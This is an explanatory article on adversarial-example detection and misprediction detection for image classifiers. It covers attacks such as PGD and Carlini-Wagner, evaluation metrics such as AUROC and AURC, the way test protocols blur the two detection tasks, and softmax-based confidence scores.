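# Detecting adversarial examples and detecting mispredictions in vision models

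## Classifiers, errors, perturbations and detector scores

An image classifier is a program that takes in an image and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "cat", "dog" or "ship". Current classifiers are neural networks, whose internal settings (the weights) come from training on images that people have already labelled. A classifier may predict the wrong label because a photograph is blurred, crowded or unlike anything in the training set. Someone can also cause an error deliberately, by altering an image so slightly that a viewer doesn't notice the change. Both kinds of wrong prediction are called *mispredictions*.

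Researchers have built two kinds of detector for use with a classifier. *Misprediction detection*, also called failure prediction or misclassification detection, ranks or flags the classifier's predictions by how likely they are to be wrong. *Adversarial detection* decides whether somebody has deliberately altered the input, regardless of whether the prediction is wrong.

### From pixels to a confidence

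A colour image reaches the network as a list of numbers, three per pixel, usually rescaled from the stored range of 0–255 to the range 0–1. Much of this research uses CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images in ten classes. Each image is 32 by 32 pixels, or 3,072 numbers. Each layer of the network multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results and passes the sums through a simple non-linear function. The image's *features* are the values in the network's inner layers, usually the last layer before the output. Lust and Condurache (2020) explain in *A Survey on Assessing the Generalization Envelope of Deep Neural Networks* that classes are easier to separate using these features than using raw pixels.

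From the features the network computes one score per class, the *logits*, and the softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities:

p_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K)), where K is the number of classes.

Suppose a classifier with three classes outputs logits of 2 for cat, 1 for dog and 0 for ship. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and dividing each by their sum, 11.11, gives probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The classifier predicts "cat", and its *confidence*, also known as the maximum softmax probability or MSP, is 0.67. If the picture shows a dog, the prediction is wrong and the *true confidence*, the probability on the correct label, is 0.24. The true confidence is unknown when the classifier is in use, because the correct label is unknown.

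If the dog logit rises from 1 to 2.5, the probabilities become 0.36, 0.59 and 0.05, and the label changes to dog. Exponentials grow fast, so modest changes in the logits produce large changes in the probabilities. This is one reason not to read a softmax probability as the chance that the prediction is right. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, fed random noise into a classifier of handwritten digits and got a confidence of 91%. On CIFAR-10, their classifier's wrong predictions had an average confidence of 80%.

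### Perturbations and the attacks that find them

A *perturbed input* is an image that someone has deliberately altered within a *perturbation budget*. The budget, written epsilon, is the largest change allowed, and it must be stated together with the norm that measures it. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single number in the image. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) describes it as a limit on how much each pixel may change, with no limit on how many pixels change. The L2 norm is the ordinary straight-line distance between the original and altered images, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

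The usual L-infinity budget on CIFAR-10 is 8/255, or 0.031 on the 0–1 scale, which is also the default in *Auto-ART* (2026), a toolkit for robustness tests. It allows a colour value stored as 128 to change to anything from 120 to 136. If all 3,072 values in an image move by the full 8/255, the L2 length of the change is about 1.74. The usual L2 budget on the same images is much tighter, at 0.5, which is enough to change every value by a little over two of its 256 levels or a single value by half the range. Carlini and Wagner concede that no such distance matches human perception exactly.

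An *adversarial example* is a perturbed input that makes the model predict the wrong label. To find one, an attacker needs a loss, which is a number that grows as the prediction gets worse. The loss is usually minus the logarithm of the model's confidence in the true label. Its gradient shows whether a small increase or a small decrease in each colour value of the image would raise the loss.

One family of attacks tries to maximize the loss within the budget. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes one step, moving every value by epsilon in the direction the gradient indicates. The basic iterative method (BIM) takes many smaller steps and clips the result back into the budget after each one. Projected gradient descent (PGD) does the same from a random starting point. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) restarted PGD 100,000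 times around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They took this as evidence that an attacker who uses only gradients will not do much better than PGD.

A second family of attacks seeks the smallest change that flips the label. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) treats the classifier as linear near the image. For a linear two-class model f(x) = w·x + b, the boundary lies at distance |f(x)| / ‖w‖. The method steps to this estimated boundary, makes a new linear approximation there, and repeats until the label changes. Carlini and Wagner's attack minimises the size of the change plus a penalty that pushes the logit of a chosen wrong class above all the others. Adding a margin to the penalty makes the classifier confident in the wrong class, so a detector that relies on low confidence can miss the attack.

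AutoAttack searches for any wrong label within the budget. Croce and Hein (2020) built it in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* because PGD can fail when its step size or loss suits the model badly, which makes the model look more robust than it is. The package runs four attacks with fixed settings: two versions of PGD that adjust their step sizes automatically, another gradient-based attack, and one that needs only the model's outputs. They ran it on more than 50 published classifiers. In all but two cases, accuracy was lower than the original paper had reported, and for 13 models the drop exceeded ten percentage points.

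These attacks remain the standard tests. *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (2026) trains a detector on PGD images and tests it on Carlini-Wagner, AutoAttack and two other attacks. *A Unified Detection Framework for AI-Related Content and Artifacts* (2026) uses FGSM, BIM, Carlini-Wagner and DeepFool for its CIFAR tests.

Attackers also differ in their goals and in what they know. A *targeted* attack aims for one particular wrong label, while an *untargeted* attack accepts any wrong label. A *white-box* attacker has the whole classifier, including its weights, while a *black-box* attacker sees only its outputs. If there is also a detector, a *detector-unaware* attack tries to fool only the classifier, while a *detector-aware* attack tries to fool both, usually by adding a term for the detector's output to the loss. *Adversarial Example Detection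 for DNN Models* (Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and colleagues, 2021) calls these two attackers zero-knowledge and perfect-knowledge, and describes a third, intermediate attacker who knows the type of detector but has to guess its details.

*Adversarial training* is the main way to harden the classifier itself. At each step, the trainer perturbs the training images to raise the loss as much as the budget allows, then adjusts the weights to lower that loss. Mądry and colleagues wrote this as a min-max problem of finding the weights that minimise the average worst-case loss.

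*Robust accuracy* is the share of test images a classifier still gets right when every image may carry the worst perturbation within the budget. Testers can only estimate it with the strongest attacks they have, so published figures are upper bounds. In 2017 Mądry and colleagues reached 46% on CIFAR-10. The most robust CIFAR-10 model that Bunzel (2026) lists in *VanillaBench* reaches 75.28% at 8/255 under AutoAttack. Its accuracy on unaltered images is 93.6%, compared with 99.5% for the best ordinary classifier. Adversarial training has improved a lot, but it lowers accuracy on unaltered images. It also leaves about a quarter of images open to attack, which is the practical reason for using a detector.

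### Scores, thresholds and error curves

Both kinds of detector compute a score for each input and flag the input if the score falls on the suspicious side of a threshold. A detector can flag a good case (a false alarm) or let a bad one through (a miss), and moving the threshold trades one error for the other.

Most papers compare detectors by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which doesn't require fixing a threshold. The curve plots the share of bad cases caught against the share of good cases flagged, over all thresholds. The area under it equals the chance that the detector ranks a random bad case as more suspicious than a random good one, so random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.

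AUROC does not depend on how rare the bad cases are. Suppose one input in a thousand is perturbed and a detector raises false alarms on 5% of clean images. It then flags about fifty clean images for every perturbed one it catches. Hendrycks and Gimpel therefore also reported the area under the precision-recall curve, where precision is the share of flagged cases that are bad. When they used confidence to detect wrong predictions on CIFAR-10, the AUROC was 93% and the precision-recall area was 43%, compared with a precision-recall area of 5% for guessing.

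Another common metric is the false positive rate at 95% true positive rate, or FPR95. In misprediction detection, the "positives" are the correct predictions. *Rethinking Confidence Calibration for Failure Prediction* (2023) sets the threshold so that 95% of correct predictions pass, and defines FPR95 as the share of wrong predictions that also pass, so lower is better.

The remaining measures concern *rejection*, which means withholding a prediction when its score falls below a threshold. *Coverage* is the share of inputs the system accepts, and *selective risk* is the error rate on those inputs. The risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage. *Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers* (Geifman, Uziel and El-Yaniv, 2018) shows this curve for a classifier on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. The classifier was wrong on 29% of all images, but on only about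 6% of the half in which it was most confident.

In an example with ten images, sorted from highest to lowest confidence, the fourth and ninth predictions are wrong.

| Images accepted | Last one accepted | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | 0.1 | 0 |
| 2 | right | 0.2 | 0 |
| 3 | right | 0.3 | 0 |
| 4 | wrong | 0.4 | 1/4 = 0.250 |
| 5 | right | 0.5 | 1/5 = 0.200 |
| 6 | right | 0.6 | 1/6 = 0.167 |
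| 7 | right | 0.7 | 1/7 = 0.143 |
| 8 | right | 0.8 | 1/8 = 0.125 |
| 9 | wrong | 0.9 | 2/9 = 0.222 |
| 10 | right | 1.0 | 2/10 = 0.200 |

The area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) is the average of the last column, 0.131. No score could reduce it to zero, because full coverage always includes the two errors. The best possible order ranks them ninth and tenth, which gives an AURC of 0.031. *Excess AURC* is the difference, here 0.100. The AUROC of the same ten images is 0.625, because the correct prediction ranks higher in 10 of the 16 pairs of one correct and one wrong prediction. Three of those 10 pairs include the error in fourth place, and seven include the error in ninth. The FPR95 is 100%, because accepting at least 95% of the eight correct predictions means accepting all eight, and the last of them ranks below both errors.

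AURC depends heavily on accuracy. For a large test set with error rate r, Geifman and colleagues estimate the best possible value as about r + (1 − r) ln(1 − r), which is 0.001 for a classifier with 5% errors and 0.047 for one with 29%. They introduced excess AURC to remove that dependence. Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) argue in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* that it does so only in part, and that AURC gives too much weight to errors at the top of the ranking. With the ten images, for example, moving an error from second place to first adds 0.1 to the AURC, while moving one from tenth to ninth adds 0.011. Their alternative, AUGRC, divides the accepted errors by all inputs instead of the accepted ones, so moving an error up one place has the same effect anywhere in the ranking. AUGRC changed the order of the methods on five of six datasets.

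The choice of curve matters less when the two scores are for equally accurate classifiers. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation* (2019) proves that, in this case, one score beats the other everywhere on the ROC curve if and only if it does so everywhere on the risk-coverage curve. Implementation can still affect the measured performance. For example, many images may share a confidence of 1, and *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) found that one existing program for computing AURC ordered such ties arbitrarily, which added noise to the result.

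### Ranking and calibration

AUROC, FPR95 and the risk-coverage measures depend only on the order of the scores, so halving every confidence changes none of them. Calibration, by contrast, concerns the values themselves, and a classifier is calibrated if its probabilities match observed frequencies, so that 40% of the predictions it makes with 40% confidence are correct. The usual measure is the expected calibration error, which sorts predictions into bins by confidence and averages the gap between mean confidence and accuracy, weighting each bin by its size.

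A classifier's confidence can be well calibrated without distinguishing errors from correct predictions, and vice versa. If a classifier is right 70% of the time and assigns a confidence of 0.70 to every image, it is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for finding the errors. A classifier that assigns 0.99 whenever it is right and 0.98 whenever it is wrong is badly calibrated, yet a threshold between the two values catches every error.

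Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Confidence Estimation*, found that many popular calibration methods made right and wrong predictions harder to tell apart by their confidence. Such methods often fix overconfidence by lowering average confidence to match accuracy, which lowers confidence in correct predictions as well as wrong ones. Better calibration is therefore not evidence of better misprediction detection.

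### Two literatures, 2016 to 2017

Work on both detection tasks in deep networks took shape within a few months. In October 2016, Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed a classifier's own confidence as the baseline for detecting mispredictions and out-of-distribution inputs (images of a kind absent from the training data). It detected mispredictions with an AUROC of 93% on CIFAR-10 and 87% on CIFAR-100. For adversarial detection, they cited a separate paper in a footnote. In February 2017, Metzen, Genewein and colleagues presented one of the first trained adversarial detectors in *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations*. They froze a trained classifier, attached a small network to one of its inner layers, and trained that network on equal numbers of original and perturbed images to output the probability that an input was adversarial. The two lines of work then developed largely separately. A 2020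 survey by Lust and Condurache found that researchers in each field tested their methods only on that field's own task.

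## Why a perturbed input and a wrong prediction are different things

An image may be untouched or perturbed, and the classifier's label for it may be right or wrong. All four combinations occur. Only an adversarial-example detector should flag a perturbed image that is labeled correctly, and only a misprediction detector should flag an untouched image that is labeled incorrectly.

| Input | Prediction | Should a misprediction detector flag it? | Should an adversarial detector flag it? |
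|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched | Right | No | No |
| Untouched | Wrong | Yes | No |
| Perturbed | Wrong | Yes | Yes |
| Perturbed | Right | No | Yes |

*Two Coupled Rejection Metrics Can Tell Adversarial Examples Apart* (Pang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) points out that most earlier work on adversarial detection assumed that adversarial inputs were misclassified. This assumption did little harm for ordinary classifiers, because strong attacks rarely fail on them. Pang and colleagues' ordinary CIFAR-10 network classified only 0.22% of images correctly under a ten-step PGD attack. The assumption does not hold for adversarially trained classifiers, which label most perturbed CIFAR-10 images correctly.

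### Cases that are hard to place

A failed attack leaves the image perturbed but the prediction correct. An adversarial detector should flag that image, but a misprediction detector that flags it rejects a correct prediction. Weak attacks often fail. In *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018) attacked a network that reads digits in photographs of house numbers (the SVHN dataset). The network still classified 56% of the images correctly after the FGSM attack, and a network of the same type classified 20% correctly on CIFAR-10. After the multi-step BIM attack, both networks classified less than 1% correctly.

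An attacker may also perturb an image that the classifier already had wrong. If the label stays wrong, both detectors should flag the image, although the perturbation did not cause the error. Researchers differ on whether this counts as an adversarial example. *MEAD* (Granese, Picot and colleagues, 2022), a framework for testing adversarial detectors, counts any perturbed image whose predicted label differs from the true one, which includes this case. *Multi-Layer Confidence Scoring for Detection of Out-of-Distribution Samples* (Capelli, de Souza Rosa and colleagues, 2025) counts only attacks on images that the classifier had labelled correctly. Lust and Condurache's formula requires only that the predicted label change. Taken literally, it also covers a perturbation that happens to correct a wrong label, in which case the image has been tampered with but the prediction is right.

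A classifier can misclassify a natural photograph with high confidence. ImageNet-A collects such images, all unaltered photographs chosen because a standard classifier got them wrong. Lust and Condurache use "adversarial" broadly enough to include images selected, as well as constructed, to cause an error. But these photographs contain no perturbation for an adversarial detector to find. They are unperturbed inputs with wrong predictions, and they are hard to catch for any misprediction detector that relies on low confidence. An attacker could submit such a photograph on purpose, which would make the error deliberate even though the image is clean.

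Ordinary blur and noise can change an image far more than an attack does, but they aren't aimed at the classifier. A misprediction detector should flag a blurred image if the classifier mislabels it, while an adversarial detector should let the image pass either way. Capelli and colleagues treat such images as a shift away from the training data, and test 13 kinds of corruption at five strengths. Lee and colleagues trained their adversarial detector on normal images, attacked images, and copies of normal images with random noise. A detector trained only on clean and attacked images might learn to flag noise of any kind. No training set can enable a detector to distinguish an image blurred on purpose from one blurred by a shaky hand when the two have the same pixels.

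### Out-of-distribution images

Suppose a CIFAR-10 classifier, whose ten labels are all kinds of animal or vehicle, receives a photograph of a house number. Any label it returns will be wrong. Someone relying on the prediction would want the system to withhold it, even though nobody has attacked the system. By the definitions above, a misprediction detector should flag the image and an adversarial detector should not. In practice, studies of misprediction usually leave such images out. Lust and Condurache say that field mainly concerns inputs from the same distribution as the training data.

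"Out of distribution" is also used more loosely to cover inputs such as a blurred picture or a drawing of a dog. These inputs have a correct label, and the classifier may well predict it. Being unlike the training data is therefore a third property of an input, separate from being perturbed and being misclassified.

Lee and colleagues grouped out-of-distribution and adversarial inputs as "abnormal" samples and built one score to detect both. An ordinary test image counts as normal in this grouping even if the classifier gets it wrong. A detector that separated normal from abnormal perfectly would therefore flag none of these errors, and their experiments did not test whether the score detects them.

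Lust and Condurache explain why one measure of abnormality may not cover natural errors, out-of-distribution inputs and adversarial examples. In the network's feature space, they place typical natural errors near the boundary between two classes, and out-of-distribution inputs far from the training data. Adversarial examples can lie in either region, or in what the survey calls low-probability pockets, which are places inside one class's territory where training images were sparse and the network assigned the wrong class.

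Experiments must therefore determine whether perturbed inputs look like outliers. *AD²* (2026), a study of attacks on self-driving systems, frames the detection task in two ways. In the first, a detector compares the current camera images with the previous frame and classifies the input as benign or as one of three named attacks. In the second, the detector looks for perturbed images as out-of-distribution anomalies. This approach needs no examples of the attack to learn from, but it may also flag unfamiliar scenes that are harmless.

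### Ten thousand images

Suppose a classifier that is 90% accurate receives 10,000 images, and an attacker has perturbed 500 of them. Without the attack, the classifier would have got 450 of those 500 right. Suppose the attack flips 80% of those 450 predictions, causing 360 new errors and leaving 90 predictions right, and the 50 that would have been wrong anyway stay wrong.

| | Right | Wrong | Total |
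|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched | 8,550 | 950 | 9,500 |
| Perturbed | 90 | 410 | 500 |
| Total | 8,640 | 1,360 | 10,000 |

Now add a detector that does its own job without a single mistake.

| | No detector | Perfect adversarial detector | Perfect misprediction detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images flagged | 0 | 500 | 1,360 |
| Errors caught | 0 | 410 (30%) | 1,360 (100%) |
| Correct predictions discarded | 0 | 90 | 0 |
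| Attacked images unreported | 500 | 0 | 90 |
| Coverage | 100% | 95% | 86.4% |
| Selective risk | 13.6% | 10% | 0% |

The perfect adversarial detector accepts 9,500 predictions, of which 950 (10%) are wrong. The perfect misprediction detector catches every error, but it doesn't flag the 90 attacked images that the model classifies correctly. Only 30% of its 1,360 alarms are attacks, and it doesn't show which ones.

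The gap also shows up in AUROC. For a detector with a yes-or-no output, counting ties as half, AUROC is (1 + share of positives flagged − share of negatives flagged) / 2. Used to detect mispredictions, the perfect adversarial detector flags 410 of 1,360 errors and 90 of 8,640 correct predictions, for an AUROC of 0.65. Used to detect attacks, the perfect misprediction detector flags 410 of 500 attacked images and 950 of 9,500 untouched ones, for an AUROC of 0.86.

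An adversarial detector can catch a larger share of errors when attacks are more common. If the attacker perturbs only 10 of the 10,000 images, attacked images account for about 8 of the 1,007 errors, so even a perfect adversarial detector catches less than 1% of them. It catches half of all errors only when the attacker perturbs about 1,090 images, or 11%.

### Two tempting arguments

The example makes it tempting to drop adversarial detection altogether, at least for anyone who cares only about errors. The reasoning goes like this:

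1. Every adversarial example is a misprediction.
2. This detector ranks mispredictions as more suspicious than correct predictions, with a high AUROC.
3. Therefore it will rank adversarial examples as more suspicious too, and a misprediction detector is enough.

The first premise is true by definition, and a researcher can measure the AUROC, but the conclusion follows only if a score that ranks natural errors well also ranks errors chosen by an attacker well. The AUROC is an average over errors that happened to occur in a test set. An attacker can search through all the altered versions of an image that the perturbation budget allows, and needs only one that gets a wrong label and an unsuspicious score.

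A classifier's own confidence can detect natural errors well but fail on adversarial images, depending on the attack. Capelli and colleagues tested two CIFAR-100 classifiers, the convolutional network VGG16 and the transformer ViT-B/16. On natural errors, confidence had an AUROC of 0.87 for VGG16 and 0.90 for ViT-B/16. On PGD images, it fell to 0.50 and 0.55, close to chance. On Carlini-Wagner and DeepFool images, it was between 0.93 and 0.96, higher than on natural errors. The results differed between attacks because, with the settings in these tests, Carlini-Wagner and DeepFool stop when the wrong label is barely ahead of the right one, whereas PGD continues until the classifier is confident in the wrong label.

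An attack can stop later without perturbing the image much more. In *Natural and Adversarial Error Detection using Invariance to Image Transformations*, Bahat, Irani and Shakhnarovich (2019) ran the Carlini-Wagner attack on photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled image collection, and increased the attack's margin for the wrong class. The perturbation hardly grew, but confidence became a much worse detector.

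Pang and colleagues set a confidence threshold that rejects at most 5% of correct predictions. On clean CIFAR-10 images, this raised the accuracy of an ordinary classifier's accepted predictions from 95.36% to 98.40%. Under PGD, accuracy fell from 0.22% to 0.18%. A threshold on the true confidence, which is unknown in use, would have given 100% in both cases. A perfect misprediction detector would therefore remove errors, as the argument assumes, but existing detectors have flaws that an attacker can look for.

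None of the attacks compared in these three studies targeted the detector, so the failure can occur even when the attacker doesn't know a detector exists. Bahat and colleagues kept their adversarial detector simple to give an attacker less to exploit. They added a trained network only for detecting natural errors, where no attacker is looking for weaknesses.

The opposite argument starts from the attacker:

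1. An attacker can make the classifier wrong on almost any image.
2. This detector removes every perturbed image.
3. Therefore the predictions that remain are trustworthy.

Both premises may hold and the conclusion can still be false, because it also assumes that the model labels untouched images correctly. Lust and Condurache make this assumption when they describe the detector's task as deciding whether an input is adversarial and the prediction therefore wrong, or the input is clean and the prediction correct. This description omits clean images that the model mislabels, all of which a perfect adversarial detector would accept. Such errors can be common. The VGG16 network of Capelli and colleagues mislabelled 23% of untouched CIFAR-100 test images.

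The premises support a weaker conclusion. If the attacker picks images at random, removing every perturbed image returns the error rate to what it would have been without an attack, which is 10% in the example. Whether 10% is good enough is a question about the classifier that can't be settled by detecting adversarial examples.

### How test protocols hide the difference

Many studies of adversarial detection score only attacks that succeeded. Aldahdooh and colleagues define the detection rate as the fraction of successful adversarial examples that the detector flags. The framework of Granese and colleagues passes a perturbed image to the detector only if the image fools the classifier. Capelli and colleagues go further and keep an attacked image only if the classifier labeled the original correctly and the attack then changed the label.

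Such rules exclude perturbed images that the model still classifies correctly, and they can remove a lot of data. In the tests by Capelli and colleagues, ViT-B/16 classified 86.64% of images correctly, and DeepFool succeeded on 53% of those. If DeepFool attacks the whole test set, only about 46% of the attacked images qualify for scoring. The Carlini-Wagner attack succeeded every time, so its results cover nearly twice as many images. Comparing the two attacks therefore also means comparing results on different sets of images.

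Selection can make a detector appear to do a job it doesn't do. We can score the perfect misprediction detector from the example, which flags only wrong labels, as an adversarial detector under three rules.

| Attacked images in the test | Untouched images in the test | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| All 500 | All 9,500 | 0.86 |
| The 410 with a wrong label | All 9,500 | 0.95 |
| The 360 whose label the attack flipped | The 8,550 with a right label | 1.00 |

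Every row uses the same detector and classifier. In the last row, the classifier gets every attacked image wrong and every untouched image right, so detecting attacks and detecting mispredictions both mean flagging the same images. We therefore can't tell from a perfect score in that row whether the detector responds to tampering or to error.

The middle row follows the rule of Granese and colleagues, who count any flagged natural image as a false positive, even if the classifier got it wrong. In the example, all 950 natural errors that the detector flags count against it. This is the correct way to score an attack detector, but someone relying on the predictions would want all 950 warnings. Granese and colleagues are also stricter than most because they attack each image in several ways and credit the detector only if it catches every attack that succeeded on that image.

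Leaving out failed attacks also hides how much the classifier contributes. Suppose an attacker perturbs 1,000 images for each of two classifiers, and fools the weak one on 800 and the strong one on 200. If a detector catches half of the successful attacks on each, its detection rate is 50% for both, but 400 attacks fool the weak classifier undetected and only 100 fool the strong one undetected. *Prior Networks for Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2018) objects that a standard ROC curve gives a system no credit for attacks that fail, and argues that an attack in deployment succeeds only if it both affects the prediction and evades detection. *Deflecting Adversarial Attacks* (2020) reports a measure based on the same idea, the *undetected rate*, which is the share of all attacked images that fool the classifier and also pass the detector. In the example, this rate is 40% for the weak classifier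 and 10% for the strong one.

The undetected rate puts failed attacks back in the denominator, but it still leaves out natural errors. It also doesn't penalise a detector for rejecting a perturbed image that the classifier got right. To account for both, a study has to report accuracy and coverage over all four cases together.

Both ways of posing the problem remain in use. *A Unified Detection Framework for AI-Related Content and Artifacts* (2026) still separates normal images from adversarial ones. *Learning to Verify* (2026) draws on work about rejection and considers prediction quality together with the share of inputs on which the model decides.

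### Who needs which answer

A person or program that acts on a prediction needs to know whether it is right, regardless of what might cause an error. A car that misreads a stop sign because of glare is in the same danger as one that misreads it because of a sticker. This user loses a correct prediction if it is rejected only because somebody tampered with the image. Pang and colleagues likewise argue that it is more reasonable to reject inputs that the classifier will get wrong than inputs that are adversarial.

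The operator of a service may instead need to know whether an input has been altered. If someone is submitting altered photographs to get past a face-recognition gate, even failed attempts matter, because the next one may work. The operator can block the account, keep the images as evidence or add a second check. A misprediction detector is poorly suited to this because, in the example, it would miss the 90 failed attempts and mix the 410 successful ones with 950 ordinary errors.

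Some defenders only need to detect inputs that are both perturbed and misclassified. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) considers driving, content moderation and biometric access, and defines the defender's primary aim as refusing every successful adversarial example within the perturbation budget. A detector could meet this aim while accepting every natural input that the model misclassifies and every perturbed input that it still classifies correctly.

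Adversarial detection can also help explain a result. Aldahdooh and colleagues describe an ordinary classifier and a hardened one that classify an image differently. The cause might be an attack or the hardened classifier's lower accuracy on clean images. An adversarial detector could help distinguish between the two, which is one reason to keep it even when the classifier is robust.

A system that needs to detect both perturbed inputs and wrong predictions can run both detectors. Bahat and colleagues suggest rejecting adversarial images with their simple score, then passing the rest to the trained detector to catch natural errors. They warn that an attacker might target the second stage by perturbing an image so that the trained detector rejects a correct prediction.

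## Confidence scores from the classifier's output

The simplest misprediction detectors use only the probabilities that a classifier outputs. They work without access to its weights or features, so a customer can run them on a classifier offered as an online service. The main scores of this kind are the maximum softmax probability (MSP), entropy, DOCTOR and Rel-U.

### Formulas and a worked example

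MSP is the largest of the K class probabilities, and a low value is suspicious. Some papers call it softmax response. Entropy uses all the probabilities:

H = −(p_1 ln p_1 + … + p_K ln p_K)

The entropy of the predicted class probabilities is zero when one class has all the probability and reaches its maximum, ln K, when all K classes are equally likely. A high value is a sign that the prediction may be wrong or the input may be adversarial.

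Granese, Romanelli and colleagues (2021), in *DOCTOR*, start from the sum of the squared probabilities:

g = p_1² + … + p_K²

If we draw two labels at random from the classifier's probabilities, g is the chance that they agree and 1 − g is the chance that they differ. DOCTOR rejects the prediction when (1 − g)/g exceeds a threshold.

Rel-U keeps the two random draws but gives each pair of classes its own weight. Dadalto, Romanelli and colleagues (2023), in *A Data-Driven Measure of Relative Uncertainty for Misclassification Detection*, define the score as the sum of d_ij p_i p_j over all pairs of classes i and j, where d_ij is zero if i and j are the same class. If every other weight is 1, the score is 1 − g, so DOCTOR is a special case. Rel-U learns the weights from predictions already known to be right or wrong. Up to a common scaling factor, the weight for two different classes is

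d_ij = max(0, λ · (mean of p_i p_j over wrong predictions) − (1 − λ) · (mean of p_i p_j over right predictions))

where λ is a setting between 0 and 1. Two classes get a large weight if they often share the probability when the classifier is wrong and seldom do when it is right. On CIFAR-10 the learned matrix gave a large weight to cat and dog, the pair that the classifier confused most. Such concentration is common. The ten-class classifier in *ShiftGuard* (2026) labelled 67 dogs as cats and 66 cats as dogs, while no other confusion involved more than 28 images.

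As an example, a classifier assigns probabilities to cat, dog and ship, in that order. They are 0.55, 0.45 and 0 for image A, and 0.60, 0.20 and 0.20 for image B. In the last row, Rel-U gives a weight of 1 to the cat-dog pair and 0.1 to the other pairs.

| Score | Image A | Image B | More suspicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.55 | 0.60 | A |
| Entropy | 0.688 | 0.950 | B |
| DOCTOR, 1 − g | 0.495 | 0.560 | B |
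| DOCTOR, (1 − g)/g | 0.98 | 1.27 | B |
| Rel-U | 0.495 | 0.272 | A |

Entropy and DOCTOR rate B as more uncertain because its remaining probability is spread over two classes. Rel-U rates A as more uncertain because A's probability is split between the two classes that the classifier tends to confuse.

Such disagreements are rare in practice. When only two classes have noticeable probability, MSP, entropy and DOCTOR all depend on the larger probability, so they rank images in the same order. In *ShiftGuard*, the rank correlation between MSP and entropy rounds to 1.000.

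### Chow's rule

If the probabilities in the example are the true ones, the prediction for A is wrong 45% of the time and the prediction for B 40% of the time. A is therefore the one to reject. MSP indicates this, but entropy and DOCTOR do not. Rejecting the predictions most likely to be wrong is known as Chow's rule, after C. K. Chow, who published on character recognition with rejection in 1957.

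Suppose a wrong prediction carries a penalty of 1 and a rejection carries a penalty of 0.2. Accepting a prediction with a 70% chance of being right has an expected penalty of 0.3, so rejecting it is better. The break-even point is a confidence of 0.8. If the system must accept a fixed number of images, it should accept those whose predictions are most likely to be right. If it accepts a prediction with a 70% chance of being right and rejects one with an 80% chance, swapping the two lowers the expected number of errors by 0.1. No swap can help once every accepted prediction is more likely to be right than every rejected one.

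Granese and colleagues derive the rule from a likelihood ratio. The most powerful detector rejects an image x when x is more than γ times as likely among wrong predictions as among right ones. Write e(x) for the true chance that the prediction for x is wrong. Bayes' theorem turns the condition into

e(x) / (1 − e(x)) > γ · P(wrong) / P(right)

The left side increases with e(x), the true probability of error, so the best detector applies a threshold to e(x). For a classifier that is wrong 10% of the time, setting γ = 1 means rejecting any input whose probability of error exceeds 10%. If the classifier's probabilities are the true ones, e(x) equals 1 − MSP, and the rule becomes a threshold on confidence.

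*Know When to Abstain* (2025) proves the same result for MSP, assuming that the confidence equals the chance of being right at every input. This assumption is much stronger than ordinary calibration, which concerns averages over groups of images. It is also stronger than MSP needs, because only the order of the confidence scores matters. The *ShiftGuard* classifier had a mean confidence of 98.1% on a set of images where its accuracy was 92.4%, but such overconfidence is harmless if it doesn't change the order.

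Recalibration does little to improve a poor ranking. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) treats ranking error as a separate cause of the gap between a real classifier and one with a perfect rejection rule. A calibration method that changes confidence scores but not their order does not reduce this error. Rabanser (2025) also concludes in *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* that calibration alone cannot fix ranking errors.

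Temperature scaling, which divides all logits by one number before the softmax, is a partial exception. It can change the MSP ranking when there are more than two classes, although *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) describes the ranking as unchanged. For example, logits of 3, 2 and −10 give a confidence of 0.73, and logits of 3, 1 and 1 give 0.79. Dividing the logits by 2 reverses the order, with confidences of 0.62 and 0.58. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* reports that the resulting improvements are real but small.

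### How well MSP ranks natural errors

Real classifiers do not output true probabilities, so the quality of the ranking has to be measured. The AUROCs that Hendrycks and Gimpel reported in 2016, 0.93 on CIFAR-10 and 0.87 on CIFAR-100, have held up. The table compares them with results from Granese and colleagues, *OpenMix* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2023), and *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*. It also gives the classifier's accuracy for each AUROC.

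| Study | Network | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 AUROC | CIFAR-100 accuracy | CIFAR-100 AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granese and colleagues | DenseNet | 95% | 0.938 | 78% | 0.869 |
| Zhu and colleagues | ResNet110 | 94.3% | 0.901 | 73.3% | 0.849 |
| Zhu and colleagues | WideResNet | 95.9% | 0.931 | 80.8% | 0.885 |
| Zhu and colleagues | DenseNet | 94.8% | 0.931 | 77.0% | 0.862 |
| *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* | Convolutional network | 94.4% | 0.937 | 73.3% | 0.873 |
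| *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* | Vision transformer | 98.8% | 0.949 | 91.6% | 0.903 |

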